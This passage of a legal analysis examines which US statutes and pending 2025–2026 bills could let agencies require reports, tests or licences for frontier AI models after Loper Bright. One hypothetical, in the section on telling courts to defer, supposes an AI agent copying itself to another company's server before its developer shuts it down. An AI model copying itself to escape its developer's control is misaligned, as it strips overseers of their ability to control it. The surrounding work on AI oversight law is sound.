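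The Act may also soon lapse. In September 2026 Congress used a stopgap funding law to move its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December, and no later extension appears to have passed. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, and would allow priority contracts only in declared emergencies and disasters. Even the higher fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but wilful refusal is also punishable by up to a year in prison.

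Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times, so it will probably do so again. But it let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, and agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that are exempt from expiry, and section 705 isn't one of them. However, section 705's own text extends the power for two years after the Act stops being in effect, so the government could argue that Alder must keep reporting. A court would have to reconcile that text with the Act's expiry provision.

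### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains the clearest licensing power, and it has no expiry date. It directs the President to control exports of goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. In January 2025, BIS used the Act to require a licence for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. This was a policy change, and no court had ruled that model weights fall outside the Act.

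Congress gave BIS wide discretion over which items to control, so a dispute would probably be about the meaning of "export". Alder exports its weights if it sends them to a data centre in Ireland, but not if it releases a chatbot in Ohio. The Act also covers an "in-country transfer", but Congress defined that as a change of user or use within a foreign country. BIS has long advised that when a foreign customer uses software on an American company's servers, this does not normally count as an export of that software. Alder could therefore serve Irish customers from Ohio without a licence.

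BIS could still use export licences to get models tested. If Alder wants to install its weights in Ireland, BIS could grant the licence on condition that CAISI tests the model first. Alder might accept, since foreign data centres give foreign customers faster service and some governments want their data kept in their own countries. But it could refuse and keep the weights in the United States, where the condition would not apply.

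BIS's export regulations mostly exempt published software and technology, even though posting model weights online for anyone to download is an export in the ordinary sense of the word. Its 2025 rule also left out models with published weights. BIS could change its regulations, but a rule against publishing weights would invite a First Amendment challenge.

Another provision of the Act could apply to releases inside the United States. It lets BIS control what Americans do, wherever they are, in relation to "specific" nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. BIS might argue that this includes releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The argument is weak, because "specific" suggests an actual weapon or weapons programme, and Alder would be selling a general-purpose product that a few buyers might misuse.

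### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies once the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and demand records about those dealings.

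An agency could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to regulate how foreigners use American AI. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on it to propose that US cloud companies report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS apparently never finalised the rule.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is much less suited to a general rule for Alder. The government could point to Alder's foreign shareholders or customers, because the statute's phrase "any interest" is broad, but it would be using a foreign emergency to regulate a largely domestic business. Congress also excluded most trade in "information or informational materials" from the President's powers under the Act. Two federal judges relied partly on that exclusion when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and Alder would argue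 that it also covers a chatbot's answers.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports and tariffs have long been used to do so. If "regulate" does not cover tariffs on imports, a court is unlikely to read it to authorize a licensing system for American software.

### The FTC Act

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act already lets the FTC order AI developers to file "annual or special" reports on their business, conduct and practices, without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, asking among other things how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. The Supreme Court read section 6(b) broadly in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), and the FTC's power under it does not expire.

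The FTC generally needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies, but fewer than ten train the most capable American models. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is therefore at least as good a basis for requiring reports as the Defense Production Act. Its main drawback is that the FTC has little experience with weapons or military secrets.

To make tests of frontier models compulsory, the FTC would have to issue a rule. It can issue rules that define unfair or deceptive practices and set requirements to prevent them. Under conditions that Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC could declare that releasing a frontier model without certain tests is unfair. After Loper Bright, a court would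 probably accept that Congress gave the FTC some discretion over what to call unfair, then decide for itself whether the rule stays within the three conditions.

Bullock thinks the FTC already has some authority to make rules against deceptive advertising that uses AI, but expects disputes over how the statute's old wording applies.

Two cybersecurity cases show how such disputes might go. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel company for unfairly exposing its guests' data to hackers, although no FTC rule dealt with hotels' cybersecurity. By analogy, the FTC could probably sue a developer that carelessly released a model that leaked its users' conversations. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that required a company to maintain "reasonable" data security, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do.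 A rule that told Alder to follow the NIST AI RMF would have the same weakness.

The FTC would have more trouble regulating the dangers particular to frontier AI. Its unfairness power protects consumers, and a stranger could use Alder's model to shut down a hospital without harming Alder's customers. The FTC could answer that the hospital's patients are also consumers. To make a rule, it would need reason to believe that releasing untested models is "prevalent", which is harder to show if every large developer does some testing. It would also have to hold hearings at which companies may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts, and rules made this way have often taken years.

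The FTC cannot require a licence for frontier AI releases. It can prohibit a practice that it has defined, but calling every release unfair until the commissioners approved it would create a permit system that Congress never mentioned.

### The Communications Act

The Communications Act of 1934, which covers communication by wire and radio, gives an agency the least authority over frontier AI. Congress defined an "information service", the lightly regulated category that now includes broadband, as a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications, which describes a chatbot well.

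The FCC could claim a general power to make rules that help it carry out its other duties, but courts have read that power narrowly. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down a rule that required new televisions to recognise copy-protection signals. The court held that the FCC could regulate the broadcast but not what a television did with the programme after receiving it. Alder could make the same argument, because much of what its model does happens after the user's message has arrived. The FCC has a stronger claim to authority when AI is part of a service it already supervises, such as a phone call.

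### What each statute supports

| Statute | Discretion in the text | Reports | Tests before release | Licence to deploy | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Wide, over what information to demand | Probably | Doubtful | No | Do the questions concern national defence? |
| Export Control Reform Act | Wide, over which exports to control | Yes, about exports | As a condition of an export licence | For exports only | Is this an export? |
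| IEEPA | Wide, once there is a foreign emergency | If there is a foreign link | Doubtful | Very unlikely | Is there a foreign interest, and does an exclusion apply? |
| FTC Act | Wide for reports, narrower for rules | Yes | Possible, but open to challenge | Very unlikely | Does the practice meet the three-part test? |
| Communications Act | Little that concerns AI models | From communications companies | No | No | Is this communication by wire or radio? |
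| NIST's statutes | None to compel anyone | No | No | No | None, because NIST has no such power to defend |

Only section 705 has an expiry date.

### Would the major questions doctrine defeat a licence?

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base emission limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the EPA set limits for coal plants so low that the industry would have had to move production to gas, wind and solar power. Six justices accepted that moving production could be described as a "system", but held that the word was too vague to authorise a decision of that size. They were suspicious because the EPA had relied on a rarely used section and Congress had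 repeatedly declined to create a similar programme.

The justices don't agree on when the major questions doctrine applies. In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a six-justice majority that IEEPA did not authorise tariffs, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the parts of his opinion that relied on the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the doctrine doesn't belong in foreign affairs.

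A general AI licence would have most of the features that troubled the Court in *West Virginia*. It would let officials decide which models more than a billion people can use, in an industry that is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. It would rest on a statute about military supply, emergencies or unfair business practices. Congress has also seen bills for something similar, including a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make developers put advanced models through an Energy Department evaluation before deployment. That bill has apparently not passed.

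Even some people who favour licensing think it needs a new statute. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call government approval of AI models sound policy, but conclude that the major questions doctrine and other parts of administrative law will require Congress to act first. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

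The government could reply that its rule is narrow. A licence might apply only to a handful of companies and only to models able to cause mass casualties. The Supreme Court has also allowed far-reaching rules that fit an agency's usual work. In January 2022 it allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at hospitals that take federal money, because the health department had long attached safety conditions to that money. On the same day it blocked a workplace-safety agency's vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, because that agency had never regulated public health so broadly.

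An old statute can sometimes cover new technology. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), decided after Loper Bright, the Court voted 7–2 to uphold a rule that applied a 1968 gun law to kits for making guns at home. The law covered anything that someone could "readily" convert into a working gun, and some of the kits took about 20 minutes to assemble.

These arguments support export licences well, because BIS has issued them for decades under explicit statutory power. They are much weaker for a licence to release a model within the United States. No federal agency has a tradition of approving general-purpose software, and the candidate statutes contain no wording as directly relevant as the statutory wording in *VanDerStok*. Limiting the licence to five companies would weaken a major-questions objection, but the agency would still lack statutory text authorizing the licence.

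### How much of this is due to Loper Bright?

A licensing rule for AI would probably have failed even in 2023, before Loper Bright, so that decision is not the main obstacle. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the FDA claimed that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug, which fits the words of its statute reasonably well. Chevron was in force, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the FDA, partly because it doubted that Congress would have delegated such an important decision so cryptically. *West Virginia* was decided two years before Loper Bright, and the majority did not apply Chevron.

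Nor does Loper Bright change much about reports, because Congress left the choice of what to ask largely to the President and the FTC.

The end of Chevron deference matters most for compulsory testing, where the statutes are arguable. Suppose BIS adopts a rule, after public comment, that its power to inspect "property" includes running tests on a developer's model. Under Chevron, BIS would have had a fair chance of winning a challenge to the rule. A developer such as Alder can now win by persuading the judge that inspecting property means looking at it, not operating it. The FTC would likewise have less room to argue that harm to people who never used a model counts as injury to consumers.

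### Do courts defer more when national security is at stake?

The Export Control Reform Act gives the government an unusual advantage in court. Congress exempted most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including section 706, on which Loper Bright rests. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interpreted "export" too broadly, an AI developer could not bring an ordinary APA challenge. It could claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court has compared the second kind of claim to "a Hail Mary pass" because it rarely succeeds.

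*Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. BIS had put a textile company in Xinjiang on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the statute did not allow BIS to list anyone on human-rights grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the listing because BIS had not clearly broken the statute, even if its reading was debatable.

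This exemption would help BIS defend a debatable control on model weights, such as one based on the claim that letting foreign customers operate a model remotely is an export. It would help much less with a licence requirement for releases within the United States, which would obviously conflict with the statute. The exemption also doesn't apply when BIS acts under other laws. The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures, though it still requires a public comment period. It does not exempt them from section 706 of the APA, so a court would decide for itself what section 705 of the Defense Production Act means.

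Judges defer more readily to officials' assessment of a danger than to their reading of a statute. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon's assessment when it upheld the exclusion of Anthropic. If BIS found that Alder's model could help a foreign army break into American computers, Alder would have little chance of overturning that finding. But in *Learning Resources*, six justices rejected the President's reading of IEEPA even though he had invoked a national emergency and foreign affairs.

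### Free speech and presidential control

A rule with a solid statutory basis could still violate the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think that the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models, but not model weights. The distinction comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal trial judge agreed that its source code was speech. People can read source code and learn from it, whereas weights are long lists of numbers meant for a machine. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew its own opinion in the case, so courts, including those in California, remain free to draw the line differently.

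Mark and Scher expect a licensing law to survive if it gives developers enough procedural protection. Courts have generally required licensing systems for speech to have clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. A requirement to keep research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Requiring developers to give officials facts about a training run is the easiest of these measures to justify, especially if the officials keep the facts confidential.

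Finally, the agencies would need the President's consent in practice. The President can dismiss FTC commissioners, and a February 2025 executive order requires agencies such as the FTC and FCC to send their significant rules to the White House for review. The President can therefore stop the FTC from proposing mandatory testing. The President could also order the FTC to begin writing a testing rule, but the hearings and subsequent lawsuits might well outlast the President's term.

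## What would a new law have to say to let AI standards bind and change?

Congress could give an agency the testing power that older statutes lack, but the required standard would be hard to specify. A statute that names today's standard will soon be out of date because developers change their methods faster than Congress amends laws. A phrase such as "generally accepted tests" lasts longer, but any developer can dispute its meaning in court.

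*How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* (Quinn, 2024), a report published just after Loper Bright, advised Congress to define AI terms clearly and to give an AI agency explicit but flexible authority. To do both, a statute must separate what Congress has decided from what the agency may change.

### Rewriting a weak definition

Senator Mark Warner's bill S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, covers models that show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition doesn't rely on a number that could become outdated. A company would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to such a model at least 21 days before release or face a fine starting at $100,000 a day.

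Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, releases a model without giving access and argues that the model's hacking ability isn't "high". The bill would create a board inside NIST to work out which capabilities count, but it wouldn't let the board define "high" by regulation or make its conclusions binding. A judge would therefore probably decide what the term means and give the board's view only Skidmore respect, so Alder could win with a good expert witness.

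A stronger clause might read:

> "Frontier model" means a general-purpose AI model that meets criteria the Secretary of Commerce sets by regulation. The Secretary shall set the criteria to cover models that could materially contribute to mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. The Secretary shall review the criteria every year and may raise or lower any threshold. Until the first regulation takes effect, the term means a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

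Alder could no longer win just by offering a better definition of "frontier model". The court would check whether the Secretary had followed the right procedure, stayed within the limits in the second sentence and given adequate reasons. If the criteria covered a spam filter, its maker would win, because a spam filter can't contribute to mass casualties. If the criteria covered Alder's model because it had broken into power-grid software during tests, Alder would have to show that the Secretary's reasoning was arbitrary. In Goodwin and Holm's sample, agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which courts found this kind of discretion.

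The last sentence of the clause gives the law effect even if an administration never issues a regulation. It is harder to guard against a Secretary who sets the criteria too high. A court could enforce the words "shall set the criteria to cover", but a member of the public may struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require to hear a case.

### Telling courts to defer

Bullock also suggested that Congress could restore Chevron for particular provisions. A statute might provide: "A court shall accept the Secretary's interpretation of 'loss of control' in section 4 if it is reasonable." This would suit a term that Congress wants to define itself but can't define completely. Suppose an AI agent copied itself to another company's server and its developer shut it down ten minutes later. The Secretary could decide whether that was a loss of control, and a judge who disagreed would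 have to accept the decision if it was reasonable.

Congress can probably do this, because Loper Bright rested on the APA, which Congress can amend. However, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that Chevron also violated the constitutional separation of powers, so a developer would certainly challenge the clause. In the closest precedent, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told courts to weigh a bank regulator's preemption decisions by factors much like Skidmore's. That shows Congress can instruct judges on how to treat an agency's view, but it asked them for less deference than Chevron did.

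Express delegation is safer than writing Chevron into law. Bullock notes that conservative and liberal jurists both accept express delegation, and that past attempts to codify Chevron have mostly failed.

### Naming an outside standard

Even with a good definition, Alder wouldn't know how to test a model. An agency with rulemaking power can adopt testing details from a published standard through incorporation by reference. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that instead writes its own standard must explain its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

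OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, describes what such a body needs: open participation, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and general agreement among the participants. ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, fits this description better than the NIST AI RMF, which a government agency wrote. Neither the 1995 act nor the circular makes a standard binding. The agency does that, normally in three steps:

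1. It proposes a rule that names the standard and the edition, and takes comments.
2. The Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules, checks that the people affected can reasonably obtain the standard, and approves the incorporation.
3. The agency issues the final rule, and the standard then binds as if the agency had printed it in full.

The approval covers only the named edition. If the rule names the 2023 edition of ISO 42001 and ISO publishes a new one in 2028, Alder must keep following the old one until the agency amends its rule. Amendments can take a long time, and some federal workplace-safety rules still cite editions of standards from the 1960s.

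The fixed-edition rule applies to agencies' regulations but not to statutes, so Congress can avoid it. S. 5061, for example, refers to a NIST report on attacks against AI systems "or successor publication". That reference is fairly harmless because the bill uses the report only as a source for one example of a security vulnerability. But if a bill tied a penalty to the successor document, NIST could change what counts as a violation without taking comments.

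The rules for cribs and other baby products offer a better model. Under a 2008 law that Congress amended in 2011, the Consumer Product Safety Commission turns private standards for these products into binding ones. When the private body notifies the commission that it has revised a standard, the new version normally becomes binding after 180 days, unless the commission decides within 90 days that it doesn't improve safety. An AI statute could work the same way, so that binding standards would update by default but an official could still reject a bad revision. Ninety days might be too short for AI, though, because experts disagree about how to test a model for deception, while crib standards cover simpler things like the gaps between slats.

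### Who can read the standard?

Private standards bodies often fund their work by selling copies of their standards. This is a problem once a standard becomes law, because people may have to pay to find out what the law requires.

ASTM, which publishes many of the crib standards, and two other standards bodies sued the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org in 2013 for posting their standards online. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that it was fair use to post standards for free and without commercial purpose once agencies had incorporated them into law. The court also found little evidence that the postings had hurt sales. It did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, so a court might rule against a company that sold copies.

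The price of ISO 42001 is trivial for Alder, but it matters more to a small company, a journalist or an injured person who wants to check whether Alder complied. NIST's own publications don't raise this problem, because works by federal employees have no copyright in the United States. A statute could require that any standard an agency incorporates be free to read online.

### How much can Congress hand over?

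The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and opponents of a broad AI statute would argue that Congress had delegated too much of it. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on that ground since 1935. The Court asks whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court declined to make the test stricter. Phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no maximum, and the FCC relies on a private company to estimate how much the fund needs. A federal appeals court had held, nine to seven, that this combination was unconstitutional.

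The Supreme Court reversed by six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power, and that it had done so here. For example, the law required "sufficient" funding, which stopped the FCC from raising more than the programme needed. The private company's role was also acceptable because it worked under the FCC, which could revise its estimates. The FCC could even approve them by not objecting for 14 days.

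The stronger definition above would very likely pass this test because it names the harms that matter, and the test doesn't require a numerical limit. A clause that told the Secretary to regulate AI "in the public interest" would be riskier, although the Court has upheld similar wording in broadcasting law. Three justices, led by Neil Gorsuch, dissented and would have applied a stricter test, which gives drafters a reason to be more specific than the current test requires.

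Private bodies need closer supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. An AI law that automatically bound Alder to whatever an industry group published next would look like the first coal law, particularly if Alder's larger rivals controlled the group. The crib mechanism is much closer to the second coal law, because the commission that oversees cribs can refuse a new industry standard.

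### What the bills of 2025 and 2026 would delegate

| Bill | Main power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Evaluate advanced models before deployment | Energy Department |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft (June 2026) | Write voluntary standards | CAISI |
| Secure AI Development Act (July 2026) | Evaluate capabilities; receive models before release | A board in NIST; the NSA |
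| "Kill switch" bill (July 2026) | Order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Set minimum rules for safety frameworks; license private verifiers; suspend models | Commerce Department |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (September 2026) | Set enforceable technical standards | A board in the Commerce Department |

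The oldest of these bills, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has severe penalties but is hard to update. A company that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Getting that approval would be little easier than passing a new law. The requirement also adds little democratic control, because Congress can already cancel a new regulation by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for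 a vote on the bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would leave standards voluntary and end CAISI's authority after three years, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's bill, which deals with emergencies rather than routine standards.

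S. 5061 would require a company to let the NSA see its model, but not to get approval before releasing it or to fix what the NSA finds, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. After testing a model, the NSA would give the company voluntary security guidance. A company that has withheld access would be fined for each day its model is available without the company "having obtained the voluntary security guidance." Obtaining the guidance would end the fine, even if the company didn't follow it.

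### The FRONTIER Act's one-way thresholds

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to solving the drafting problem. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue regulations, after notice and comment, on what developers' safety frameworks must contain, and would review the regulations every year. The bill expressly delegates this authority and sets clear boundaries on it by listing the topics and defining catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms as California's SB 53.

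The definition of a frontier model is weaker. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Suppose better algorithms let Alder match today's most dangerous models with half that much computing. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, but a court would hold the official to the word "increase", and Alder's model would escape. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", so this may be deliberate. Letting the official move the threshold both ways would fix it. (The bill's text of 22 July also prints the threshold as "10✖26", which is 260 operations. The summary has the right figure, and a judge would almost certainly correct the slip.)

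The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether they keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as "acceptable" when a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks, but doesn't explain how to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for the assessments but has no express power to define "acceptable", so courts might end up defining it.

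The verifiers would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because the Under Secretary would approve their methods and could revoke their licences, and only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. The bill also makes them immune from most lawsuits. An injured person could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, and a verifier could not be guilty of that if it followed its duties under the bill and the Under Secretary's regulations, "guidelines, or recommendations". Nonbinding guidance would therefore affect who gets compensation.

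The bill is H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### The bill blocked on 29 September

Warner's second bill would delegate more. Belmore (2026) identifies it as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected.

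Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports on a then-unnumbered bill under which an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Unlike the board in S. 5061, this one could create duties, so a court would mainly ask whether each standard stayed within the power Congress had granted.

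Cruz objected to this, arguing that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal answer to the patchwork of state laws. A law could address some of his concern and still make standards binding. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a developer could quickly challenge an emergency suspension before an administrative hearing officer and then in a federal court. But if judges set the standards, developers would have to wait for lawsuits to learn what tests they needed to run.

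Other senators had been negotiating a different approach. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they might let the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The wording of the law would affect who decides whether a developer's proof is good enough. A judge may decide if the law requires "proof of reasonable care", but if it requires "proof satisfactory to the Secretary", the Secretary decides and the judge only checks that the decision was lawful and reasoned.

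Those talks had stalled by the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing his own bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November. His co-sponsor Brian Schatz wanted Congress to take up the issue when it returned, or sooner if AI caused a catastrophe.
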